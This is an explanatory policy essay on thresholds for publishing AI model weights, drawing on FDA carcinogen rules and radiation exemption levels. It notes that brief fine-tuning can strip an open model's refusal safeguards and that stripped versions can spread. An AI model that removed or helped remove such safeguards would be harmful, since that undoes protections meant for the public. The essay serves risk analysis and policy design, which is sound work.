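# Setting acceptable marginal risk thresholds for releasing model weights

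## What a threshold for releasing model weights has to decide

A marginal risk threshold is a limit on how much a decision may add to the risk that already exists. In AI policy, the decision is usually whether to publish a model's weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Developers who publish weights often argue that the release adds little risk beyond what existing models and search engines already create. This argument is reasonable, but it is incomplete until someone specifies how much added risk is acceptable and what baseline to measure it against. Regulators of chemicals, food additives and radiation have faced similar questions for about seventy years and have set several different kinds of threshold. Whether any of these suits model weights depends partly on what happens when a developer publishes them.

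### What publishing weights gives up

A model's weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and determine the model's output for a given input. A developer that keeps the weights private lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API), so every request runs on computers the developer controls. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so a hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers can study its inner workings directly. Such a release usually includes less than the phrase "open source" suggests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

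In return for these benefits, the developer gives up control. With a hosted model, it can watch for patterns of abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. It can do none of this once people run the model on their own machines. It also can't update the copies they have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, observes that a company can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. People who want to exploit the flaw will keep using the old version.

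Released weights contain whatever the model learned in training, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests. According to Tse and colleagues, further training on a small number of harmful examples can remove that tendency, and one skilled team can then pass the modified model on to people who couldn't have modified it themselves. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never acquired, though a user can still supply the missing information from outside.

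Finally, the developer cannot take the model back. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, mentions Mixtral 8x7B. The French company Mistral AI published it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party who could stop the copying. Even when a developer uses an ordinary hosting site, deleting the page does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

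The choice is lopsided because a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall weights it has already published. Withholding a harmless model deprives the public of its benefits for as long as the delay lasts, while the harm from publishing a dangerous one continues for as long as the model is useful to someone who means harm. After publication, the only remedies left are better defences or policing. A food regulator that has misjudged an additive can order it off the shelves, but a threshold for weights has to be applied before release, on whatever evidence exists by then.

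### Marginal risk as a difference

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Marginal risk is the difference between two such quantities:

*marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without the release)*

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same idea as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Everything after the minus sign in the formula is the baseline, the state of the world against which that increase is measured.

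A dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if an equally capable one is already public. Suppose that, without capable AI models, the chance of a successful attack on a country's hospital computers is 1 in 1,000 each year. The first open-weight model raises it to 11 in 1,000. A second developer then publishes an equally capable model, but almost everyone who would misuse it already has the first one, so the chance rises only to 11.5 in 1,000. The second release has a marginal risk of 0.5 in 1,000, a twentieth of the first release's, although the two models are equally dangerous in an attacker's hands. If the developers had published in the opposite order, the two figures would be swapped.

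Marginal risk therefore depends on when a model is released as well as on the model itself. It also depends on who chooses the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists comparisons that developers make with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own last model and competitors' models, and these comparisons can give different results. A limit on the marginal risk (the 0.5) does not limit the total risk (the 11.5) that people live with.

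### Four lines that are easy to confuse

A regulator can compare its estimate of the risk it cares about with more than one threshold. People arguing about open weights often switch between these thresholds.

The lowest is the *de minimis* level, below which the risk is trivial, so a regulator takes no action and nobody has to show that the activity has benefits. An *acceptable* level is whatever risk a decision-maker permits, and it may be far above the de minimis level if the benefits are large enough. Above the *unacceptable* level, the regulator forbids the activity, and ordinary benefits do not justify an exception.

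British nuclear regulation uses a scheme of this kind with numerical limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (a year's operation of one plant) and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. A risk between the two, such as 1 in 100,000, is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this condition back to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

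This distinction affects what a developer has to prove. Evidence about risk is enough to support a *de minimis* claim, which is that the release adds almost no risk. Claiming that the release is acceptable because it does more good than harm also requires evidence about benefits. A developer who switches from the first claim to the second when the risk estimate comes out high is no longer defending the original claim.

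Tse and colleagues apply the British risk categories to open weights. They recommend full release where the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped of safeguards, and suspension where it is unacceptable. In the tolerable zone between, they recommend staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. They leave unrestricted publication off this list with good reason, because a tolerable risk in the British sense presupposes an operator who can go on reducing it, and someone who has published weights has given up most of the means of doing so. The tolerable zone therefore nearly disappears for full release. Tse and colleagues don't give numbers for the zones, and they say that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

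The levels above are risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A *capability threshold* limits what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk thresholds because tests can measure capabilities more reliably than anyone can estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose the capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide. Their example of a risk threshold is already a limit on marginal risk, under which the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

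Using capability as a stand-in for marginal risk loses information, however. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often neglect the circumstances in which harm would occur, such as who the attackers are. These thresholds also omit the baseline, so the two models in the hospital example would cross exactly the same ones even though their marginal risks differ by a factor of twenty. A capability score also doesn't reflect how the developer releases the model, which is why Tse and colleagues want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than hosted ones.

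### One person's risk and everyone's

Any of the risk thresholds can apply to either a person or a population. Individual risk is the chance that one specified person comes to harm, and population risk is the expected number of people harmed across everyone exposed. For example, chemical regulators have long used a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. That risk is negligible for any one person, but if all 330 million people in a country the size of the United States bear it, the expected number of cases is about 330, or roughly five a year over a seventy-year lifetime.

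The risk to each person and the total expected loss describe the same exposure, but regulators who look at only one of these figures can reach different verdicts depending on which they choose. The gap between the two figures is likely to be wide for open weights, because a misused model can threaten people who have never used it, and a very small chance of harm to each of them can add up to a large expected loss.

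### How the marginal-risk test entered AI policy

The test took its present shape in early 2024. In October 2023, President Biden had signed an executive order that, among other things, asked for a report on models with widely available weights. The surrounding debate was going badly, partly because researchers were comparing models against different baselines, or none. One researcher could correctly show that an open language model gave accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and another could correctly reply that the same information was on the internet.

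Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed that any claim about misuse should go through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how it would happen, who would attempt it and with what resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, in the absence of open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
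4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add once one has taken the existing risk and defences into account.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The authors worked through two cases and reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for attackers looking for flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools, some of them free, and defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems. The authors also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open models. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but people could now adapt open image models to depict a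 specific person, and others without any expertise could then run the adapted model on a laptop or a phone. There were documented victims and no good defences. The finding on software flaws applies only to the models of early 2024, and the authors expected it to change as capabilities and defences changed.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published misuse studies against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Four, on targeted phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biological weapons, did not assess the marginal risk itself, which is the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues said these gaps left the studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but did not make them wrong.

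It did not show that the risk was low, either. When evidence is missing, the outcome depends on whether the burden of proof falls on the critic who wants the weights withheld or the developer who wants to publish them. The irreversibility of release is a reason to put at least some of that burden on the developer, but the six steps do not assign it. The paper acknowledges that the steps also give no way of weighing marginal risk against marginal benefit and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The framework is a procedure for measuring marginal risk and does not set a threshold. Such measurement has been slow to catch on. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

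NTIA, which wrote the report that the executive order requested, adopted the marginal approach after receiving 332 public comments. Its version was stricter. A risk was marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and less capable models, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation. A danger that open and closed models posed equally did not count, however large it was. That makes sense for an agency deciding whether to single out open weights for restriction, but it would be a poor test of whether a model is safe, as the agency acknowledged when it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

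On 30 July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof of a danger may appear only after the release that a restriction could have prevented. NTIA's *Recommendations* therefore called for warning indicators for each risk, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses prepared in case a threshold was crossed. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

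President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, but policymakers in Washington later considered restrictions again. By September 2026, they had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

NTIA wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open one. Public comments quoted in its report, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, estimated this time at about six months to a year and a half. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available closed model, first reached Kimi's overall score 64 days before Kimi's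 release and 93 days before 3 December. A government that waited for a publicly available model to reach that level before deciding whether to allow it in open models would have had about two months to decide.

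## Risks too small to regulate: chemicals and food additives

American regulators came to define a trivial level of risk even where food law seemed to allow none. In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that a new food additive was safe before they used it. Under the Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, no additive could count as safe if it was "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress passed a similar clause for colourings in 1960. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, could judge whether a cancer test was sound, but once it accepted a positive result, it had to refuse the additive, however small the amount.

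The scientific reason for this strictness was that many cancer researchers doubted carcinogens had a threshold dose below which they did no harm. Toxicologists believed that most poisons did have one, so they took a dose that left test animals unharmed, divided it by a safety factor, usually 100, and treated the result as safe for people. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told Congress in 1960 that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, and that the government would ask for permission to allow small amounts if scientists ever found a way.

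### The "no residue" exception

The clause caused trouble for farmers who used diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that makes cattle grow faster. DES is a carcinogen, but cattle excrete it quickly. In 1962 Congress made an exception that let farmers feed a carcinogen to livestock if it did the animals no harm and FDA-approved methods found "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs.

A drug's legality now depended on how good the test was. The Department of Justice's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), a legal opinion on the exception, recounts that Representative Leonor Sullivan objected to this before the vote. She said the government had already spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market after finding residues in the skin of birds it had considered safe. Her amendment to delete the exception failed.

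Chemists then learned to detect much smaller amounts. According to Merrill (1978), in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*, they could detect nothing below about 50 parts per million in 1958, but twenty years later they could detect parts per trillion. A drug that left no detectable residue in meat in one decade could therefore leave detectable residue in the next, even though neither the drug nor the meat had changed.

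*When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks, 2019) describes the same difficulty with aflatoxin, a carcinogenic mould poison found on peanuts. The Delaney Clause did not apply because nobody had added the aflatoxin, but the FDA still set its limit at roughly the lowest level laboratories could detect. The limit was 30 micrograms per kilogram at first and 20 by the early 1970s. By 1972 laboratories could detect 2 micrograms per kilogram, and a limit that low would have condemned a large part of the peanut crop.

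Rodricks, then a scientist at the FDA, also saw that a chemical's detection limit was unrelated to how dangerous it was. A potent carcinogen that was hard to detect could legally remain in food at a higher concentration than a weak one that was easy to detect. In 1974 he took a memo on the problem to the FDA's head of toxicology, who gave him some papers that suggested another approach.

### From 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million

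In 1961, Nathan Mantel, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, and his colleague William Bryan proposed fitting a curve to the results of animal experiments and extending it down to doses too low to test. They looked for the dose at which the curve gave a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million, and called that dose "virtually safe".

The FDA had already begun to build a rule on this idea, which it developed in its "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings (1973, 1977 and 1979). The agency would calculate the concentration of a drug in food that matched a chosen risk, and the manufacturer would have to supply a test able to detect that concentration. "No residue" would then mean that a test of known sensitivity had found nothing. The 1973 proposal used Mantel and Bryan's risk level of 1 in 100 million, which the FDA described as "arbitrary but conservative". The 1977 rule raised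 the level a hundredfold, to 1 in a million.

The FDA explained the change when it proposed the rule again in 1979. Many comments had called the original figure needlessly strict, and the agency had concluded that the figure restricted useful products without a matching gain in public health. It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase the risk of cancer, so that farmers and food companies could use the substances Congress had meant to allow. Outside suggestions ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA admitted that it was hard to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and said it took the more cautious number.

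Wanting to set the level as high as possible means considering benefits, which play no part in setting a pure *de minimis* level. The agency presented the figure as "of insignificant public health concern", but it was already something of a compromise between a trivial risk and an acceptable one.

Rodricks credits the choice to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief lawyer in the early 1970s, who settled on it after long discussions with the scientists. Hutt changed the description of the dose from "virtually safe" to "safe" because, he used to say, the FDA did not permit carcinogens that were only virtually safe.

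Other agencies adopted the one-in-a-million criterion and lost track of its origin. In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, the consultant Kelly (1991) reported on an informal telephone survey of federal and state agencies that used it. None of the officials she reached knew the basis for it. A summary by the NMFRC, a resource centre for the metal-finishing industry, adds that she and her co-author Cardon found no readily available document explaining its origin.

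The FDA published its reasons for the number in 1979, so the survey does not show that the number had no basis. But those reasons concerned drug residues in meat, and by 1991 regulators were applying the number to the clean-up of hazardous waste sites. The FDA had adopted it as a level of essentially no risk, while at a waste site it became a level that someone had to pay to reach. Kelly's complaint that this was often infeasible is fair, whether or not the number was suitable for cattle drugs.

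### Extrapolating from rats to people

No experiment can observe a risk of one in a million directly, because it would take about a million animals to produce a single extra tumour. Experimenters instead give large doses to a few hundred rats or mice, see risks of perhaps 1 in 10 or more, and calculate downwards. The usual calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose:

1. Find a dose that gives an extra tenth of the animals tumours. Suppose it is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.
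2. Draw a straight line from that point down to zero dose and zero extra risk. Its slope is 0.1 ÷ 10, or 0.01 per milligram per kilogram.
3. Divide the target risk by the slope. For one in a million, 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 gives 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram per day.
4. Multiply by a person's weight. Someone who weighs 60 kilograms could take in 0.006 milligrams, or 6 micrograms, a day.

The argument for a straight line comes from biology. Crump (2018) explains in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* that scientists had come to think a mutation in a single cell could start a cancer. If so, a chemical that causes such mutations probably has no harmless dose, and doubling a low dose should roughly double the risk. Carcinogens that act in other ways may well have a harmless dose, in which case the line overstates their danger and the true risk at 6 micrograms could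 be zero.

Experiments cannot settle how large the risk is at low doses. In the 1970s, as Rodricks recalls, statisticians produced several models that fitted the animal results equally well but gave very different risks at low doses. Opponents of risk assessment used the disagreement to discredit the whole method. The FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the straight-line model largely because it gave a more dependable upper limit on risk.

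The choice of model can matter more than the choice of target. Mantel and Bryan's curve falls by one standard deviation on a normal distribution for each tenfold cut in dose. If both methods start from a dose that gives a tenth of the animals tumours, and one ignores the statistical margins, they allow the following amounts:

| Method | Target lifetime risk | Allowed dose, as a share of the test dose |
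|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan's curve (1973 proposal) | 1 in 100 million | about 1/21,000 |
| Mantel and Bryan's curve (1977 rule) | 1 in 1 million | about 1/3,000 |
| Straight line (the FDA's later method) | 1 in 1 million | 1/100,000 |

After the FDA changed both its risk target and its model for estimating risk, it accepted a nominal risk a hundred times higher than in 1973 but allowed a dose about five times lower. Readers can therefore tell little about how strict a regulator is from a "one in a million" threshold unless they know how the regulator estimates the risk.

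### What the courts allowed

The FDA's rule for animal drugs rested on an exception that Congress had written. Elsewhere the agency had to rely on the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with trifles"). Two 1979 decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington encouraged the agency to do so.

In *Alabama Power v. Costle*, an air pollution case, the court reasoned that unless Congress had been "extraordinarily rigid", an agency could probably exempt cases where "the burdens of regulation yield a gain of trivial or no value". But the court added that an agency could not exempt something merely because the costs of regulating it exceeded the benefits.

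*Monsanto v. Kennedy* concerned plastic drinks bottles that released minute amounts of the chemical acrylonitrile into the drink. The FDA had banned the bottles because some migration was inevitable, which made acrylonitrile a food additive. The court sent the decision back, saying the FDA could leave a substance outside the legal definition of an additive if the amount reaching food was too small to raise any safety concern. The Delaney Clause would then not apply to that substance.

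In practice, the FDA already tolerated small cancer risks. *Cancer Risk Management* (Travis et al., 1987) reviewed the agency's eleven decisions between 1980 and 1985 on carcinogens that reach food indirectly, for example from packaging, and found that it had required no risk reduction in any of them. According to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (Cooper, 1985), the agency went further in June 1985 and took steps that replaced the principle of no risk with one of minimal risk.

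The test case involved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists estimated the lifetime risk to a user at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. At these worst-case rates, if all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used both dyes, the expected number of cancers over their lifetimes would have been about 0.01 from the orange dye and 27 from the red. The FDA approved the dyes in 1986, and the campaign group Public Citizen sued.

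The judges in *Public Citizen v. Young* agreed that the risks were trivial. Williams (1987), writing for the court, noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days would carry a one-in-a-million risk. The court nevertheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". A neighbouring passage of the same law required the agency to weigh exposure and other factors for every other kind of hazard, but the passage on cancer allowed no weighing. Congress had also rejected a proposal to let scientists approve minute amounts.

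Williams suggested why a legislature might have wanted a rule this rigid. Cancer alarmed the public, legislators thought dyes had little value beyond appearance, and Congress could always change the law if the rule turned out badly. He also pointed out that banning trivial risks of one kind can increase total risk, a problem nobody seemed to have raised with Congress. A manufacturer that could not use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million might legally switch to a dye that was toxic in some other way, with a risk of 1 in 10 million.

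A second appeals court reached the same conclusion about food additives in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), which concerned pesticide residues in processed food. Congress responded in 1996 by removing pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and giving them a separate safety standard.

Even the exception for animal drugs had a strict limit. The FDA had been treating a drug as leaving "no residue" if the residue posed a risk below one in a million, whether or not a test found it. In 1995 the Department of Justice concluded that a residue detected by an approved test cannot count as no residue. The FDA could still decide how sensitive the approved test had to be, and it did not have to adopt better tests as they were invented. The Department acknowledged in a footnote that the practical result might be the same, because the FDA could approve a test just sensitive enough to detect residues at the one-in-a-million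 level but not below it. In a 2002 rule, the FDA deleted its old definition of "no residue" but kept the one-in-a-million calculation.

The clause still applies to colourings. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and in medicines that people swallow, because male rats given large amounts had developed thyroid tumours. The FDA said that the hormonal effect behind the tumours does not occur in humans and that the evidence did not show a danger to people, but it applied the clause as written. When Williams wrote his opinion in 1987, the agency was still investigating whether this indirect mechanism might exempt the dye, and he declined to rule on the question. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using the dye.

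### Exempting substances that nobody has tested

The dyes had gone through years of testing, but thousands of other substances can pass into food in tiny amounts from the plastics, glues and coatings in packaging. Merrill put the number at up to 10,000. Testing every one on animals would be expensive and would mostly confirm that such small amounts have very little effect.

In 1967 John Frawley, a former FDA scientist working for the chemical company Hercules, argued that a packaging substance needed no study of its own if it made up less than 0.1 parts per million of the diet and was not a pesticide or heavy metal. He had collected 220 long-term feeding studies and found that, apart from those two groups, hardly anything harmed animals at 10 parts per million of their diet. He divided that level by the customary safety factor of 100 to get his threshold.

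Acrylonitrile is the obvious objection to Frawley's rule. It is neither a heavy metal nor, in this use, a pesticide, and manufacturers said they could make bottles that released too little of it for any test to detect. The rule would have allowed such bottles without study. Merrill records that by the late 1970s new experiments had raised serious questions about the chemical's safety, and in 2024 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as carcinogenic to humans. The risk from one bottle may still have been negligible, but Frawley's argument could not show this, because a safety factor assumes there is a dose below which a chemical is harmless, and a carcinogen may not have one.

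An exemption for untested substances therefore had to allow for the possibility that one of them causes cancer. Rulis (1987), writing about the FDA's thinking, warned that even a small exposure to a potent carcinogen could carry a significant risk, and proposed a statistical approach. Scientists had by then measured the potency of several hundred carcinogens. The FDA could use the straight-line method to estimate the risk each would pose at a given concentration, then pick a concentration at which most of them would pose a risk below one in a million.

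In 1995 the FDA adopted such a level, called the *threshold of regulation*, for substances in food packaging and equipment. It is 0.5 parts per billion of the diet, which is the same as 0.5 micrograms per kilogram. The FDA assumes that a person eats and drinks 3 kilograms a day, so the exposure is:

*0.5 micrograms per kilogram × 3 kilograms per day = 1.5 micrograms per day*

That is two hundred times stricter than Frawley's figure. The substance must also not be a known carcinogen, and its chemical structure must give no reason to suspect that it is one. The manufacturer must apply with an estimate of exposure and any existing toxicity data, and the FDA can withdraw the exemption if new evidence appears.

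An exempted substance exceeds the target risk only if it is a carcinogen and a sufficiently potent one. Suppose that one untested substance in ten is a carcinogen, and that four carcinogens in ten are potent enough to pose a lifetime cancer risk above the target of one in a million at 1.5 micrograms a day. The chance that an exempted substance exceeds the target is then 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. The FDA accepts that a few exemptions will be mistakes. Most of these mistakes will be small, since a substance ten times over the target still poses a lifetime risk of only 1 in 100,000.

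### Sorting chemicals by structure

The *threshold of toxicological concern* extends this reasoning by setting different limits for different kinds of molecules. In 1978, Cramer, Ford and Hall published a series of 33 questions that sorts chemicals into three classes by structure. Class I contains simple molecules that the body readily breaks down. Class III contains molecules whose structure suggests toxicity or gives no reason to presume they are safe. Class II contains those in between.

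In 1996, Munro and colleagues calculated an intake limit for each class, using animal studies of 613 substances. For each class they found the dose below which only 5% of the tested substances had any harmful effect. In Class III that dose was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. They divided it by 100 and multiplied it by a body weight of 60 kilograms to get a limit of 0.09 milligrams (90 micrograms) per person per day. In 2004, Kroes and colleagues added two stricter limits for structures that Munro's classes did not cover well enough.

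| Structure | Daily intake per person that needs no further toxicity testing |
|---|---|
| Class I | 1,800 micrograms |
| Class II | 540 micrograms |
| Class III | 90 micrograms |
| Organophosphates (a group that includes many nerve-poisoning insecticides) | 18 micrograms |
| Features that suggest damage to DNA | 0.15 micrograms |

Some substances get no exemption at any level. The European Food Safety Authority's 2019 guidance excludes metals, proteins, steroids, radioactive substances, nanomaterials and chemicals that build up in the body, in some cases because the reference data contain too few examples. It also excludes the most potent families of carcinogens, including chemicals that resemble aflatoxin, because even 0.15 micrograms might be too much.

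So a substance can go untested only if someone knows both its class and how much of it people will consume. A Class I chemical still needs study if people eat grams of it, and an aflatoxin-like chemical needs study no matter how little they eat.

### What could play the part of structure in a model

Regulators of open weights might want a similar exemption, since checking whether every small model could help someone make biological weapons would take effort away from evaluating dangerous ones. Some models seem easy to exempt by purpose, much as Class I covers simple molecules. For example, a model that transcribes speech or forecasts the weather could not plausibly cause most of the harms that worry governments. Deciding which general-purpose language models to exempt is harder.

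The most popular stand-in for structure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows this number before testing the model, and the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. But a molecule's toxicity stays the same, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A compute limit that separated harmless models from dangerous ones in 2023 would therefore need regular revision, and the revisions would depend on tests of recent models.

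Another difficulty is that people who download weights routinely retrain them, whereas people who buy a plastic bottle do not turn its ingredients into other chemicals. A class exemption would therefore have to cover everything that users could cheaply make from the model, including versions without its safeguards.

An open-weight release also has no equivalent of a dose. The 1.5-microgram threshold limits the damage from a mistaken exemption because the packaging's recipe fixes how much reaches the food. A developer cannot publish a small amount of a model, and a single copy gives an attacker all of its capabilities, so all the protection would have to come from choosing the class correctly.

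The chemists could check their threshold against 613 substances with measured effects. No comparable collection exists for models. Developers have many capability scores, but few studies connect those scores to actual harm to people. There is also no counterpart to the single-cell theory of cancer that would justify extrapolating from scores to harm.

This tolerance for errors does not carry over well to model weights. If 4% of exempted packaging chemicals exceed the target, some cancer risks are slightly higher. But an exemption for models has failed if 4% of them could help someone cause an epidemic, even if the rest are harmless. A regulator would have to define the exempt class by the most dangerous model it might let through, so the class would be much smaller.

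The list of exclusions transfers better to AI models. Models trained on genetic or protein sequences can be small by the standards of language models and still matter for biological weapons, just as a trace of a potent carcinogen matters in food. President Biden's 2023 executive order asked developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the limit a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These limits were for reporting, and a limit below which weights could be released without any test would presumably have to be lower still.

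When developers test a model, a finding of "no significant uplift" depends on the size of the trial, just as "no residue" depended on the laboratory's equipment. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a harmful task with a search engine and 15% complete it with the model. With 50 people in each group, about five would succeed with the search engine and seven or eight with the model, and researchers would usually find no significant difference. The FDA avoided this problem by first choosing the risk it cared about and then requiring a test sensitive enough to detect it. A regulator of open weights could do the same by setting the smallest uplift that matters and rejecting any trial too small to detect it.

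## Trivial doses of radiation and the comparison with natural background

Radiation regulators have also had to decide which risks are too small to regulate. They can compare an added dose with the natural background radiation that everyone already receives from rocks, space and the potassium in their own body, a kind of comparison the FDA could seldom make. Similarly, developers compare a new model with the models already available.

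### The sievert and the straight line

The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that reflects the likely harm. It is based on the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, adjusted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs exposed. One sievert is a very large dose, so regulators usually work in thousandths (millisieverts) or millionths (microsieverts). Natural background averages about 2 millisieverts, or 2,000 microsieverts, a year. American regulators use the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert, so 1 millirem is 10 microsieverts.

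Large doses cause burns and other injuries that do not occur below a threshold dose. Regulators assume that cancer has no such threshold. Under the *linear no-threshold model* (LNT), the added chance of cancer is proportional to the dose, so halving a dose halves the added risk. The current estimate is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert.

This is the same straight line that the FDA drew for chemicals, but the evidence comes from people, mainly survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. Their extra cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 millisieverts. Below that, the effect is too small to distinguish from the cancers that occur anyway. In a 2026 proposal to revise its rules, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cites an estimate that 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 10 millisieverts. The model predicts 5 extra deaths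 on top of about 2,000, but chance could easily move the total by 40 in either direction, so a study of this group could neither detect the extra deaths nor rule them out.

Adding up everyone's dose gives the *collective dose*, measured in man-sieverts. If 1,000 people each receive 1 millisievert, or 100,000 people each receive 10 microsieverts, the collective dose is 1 man-sievert and the model predicts 0.05 deaths. Collective dose measures population risk only if risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. If 10 microsieverts did no harm, nobody in the larger group would die from it. In 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie most national rules, advised against predicting deaths by adding up trivial doses across very large populations.

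### How the 10-microsievert exemption came about

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that most governments use. The IAEA's *Principles for the Exemption of Radiation Sources and Practices from Regulatory Control* (1988) was a first international consensus on which sources regulators could leave alone. Linsley, in *International Developments on the Concepts of Exclusion, Exemption and Clearance*, and the ICRP's *The Scope of Radiological Protection Regulations* (2006), a draft for comment, describe how the agency reached a figure:

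1. Choose a risk that people ignore. The IAEA took an annual chance of death between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million.
2. Divide by the risk per sievert, which scientists then put at 1%. The result is 10 to 100 microsieverts a year.
3. Compare this with nature. The IAEA judged that one to a few per cent of natural background, or 20 to 100 microsieverts, was also trivial.
4. Allow for people who meet several exempted sources, by taking the bottom of the range, about 10 microsieverts.

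The starting point had little evidence behind it. The IAEA described as "widely held, although speculative" the view that few people would spend their own money to reduce an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, and even fewer at 1 in a million. Accounts of the last step also differ. Linsley, who worked at the IAEA, presents it as a deliberate allowance for several sources. The ICRP draft attributes it to simplification and loose reading, which turned "some tens of microsieverts" into "of the order of 10" and then into plain 10.

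The risk estimate has since risen from 1% to about 5% per sievert, so the exemption level now corresponds to a higher risk:

*10 microsieverts a year × 5% per sievert = 5 in 10 million a year*

On the current estimate, the annual risk is 1 in 2 million, from a dose equal to about 0.5% of natural background. This risk is still within the range the IAEA first judged trivial, but it leaves less room for exposure to several sources. On the 1988 estimate, a person could receive the full exempted dose from ten sources before the annual risk reached 1 in a million, whereas two sources are now enough. Linsley argues that people are unlikely to receive a significant dose from more than one exempted source at a time. Yet the IAEA's *Application of the Concept of Exemption*, published in 2023, still gives exposure to more than one source as the reason for choosing 10 microsieverts a year.

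The IAEA's figures are also annual, whereas the FDA's one in a million for drug residues covers a lifetime. Someone who received 10 microsieverts every year for 70 years would have a lifetime risk of 35 in a million. Most people near an exempted source receive much less, because the limit applies to those with the highest doses.

An exemption requires more than a small expected dose. Regulators must also consider unlikely accidents, for which the IAEA suggests a separate limit of 1 millisievert in a year. An applicant can meet this condition by showing that the source contains too little material to give anyone a large dose. Regulators may not exempt a practice whose benefits do not justify it, such as adding radioactive material to toys or food. They also count everything on a site together, so the owner cannot divide a large source into several exempt ones.

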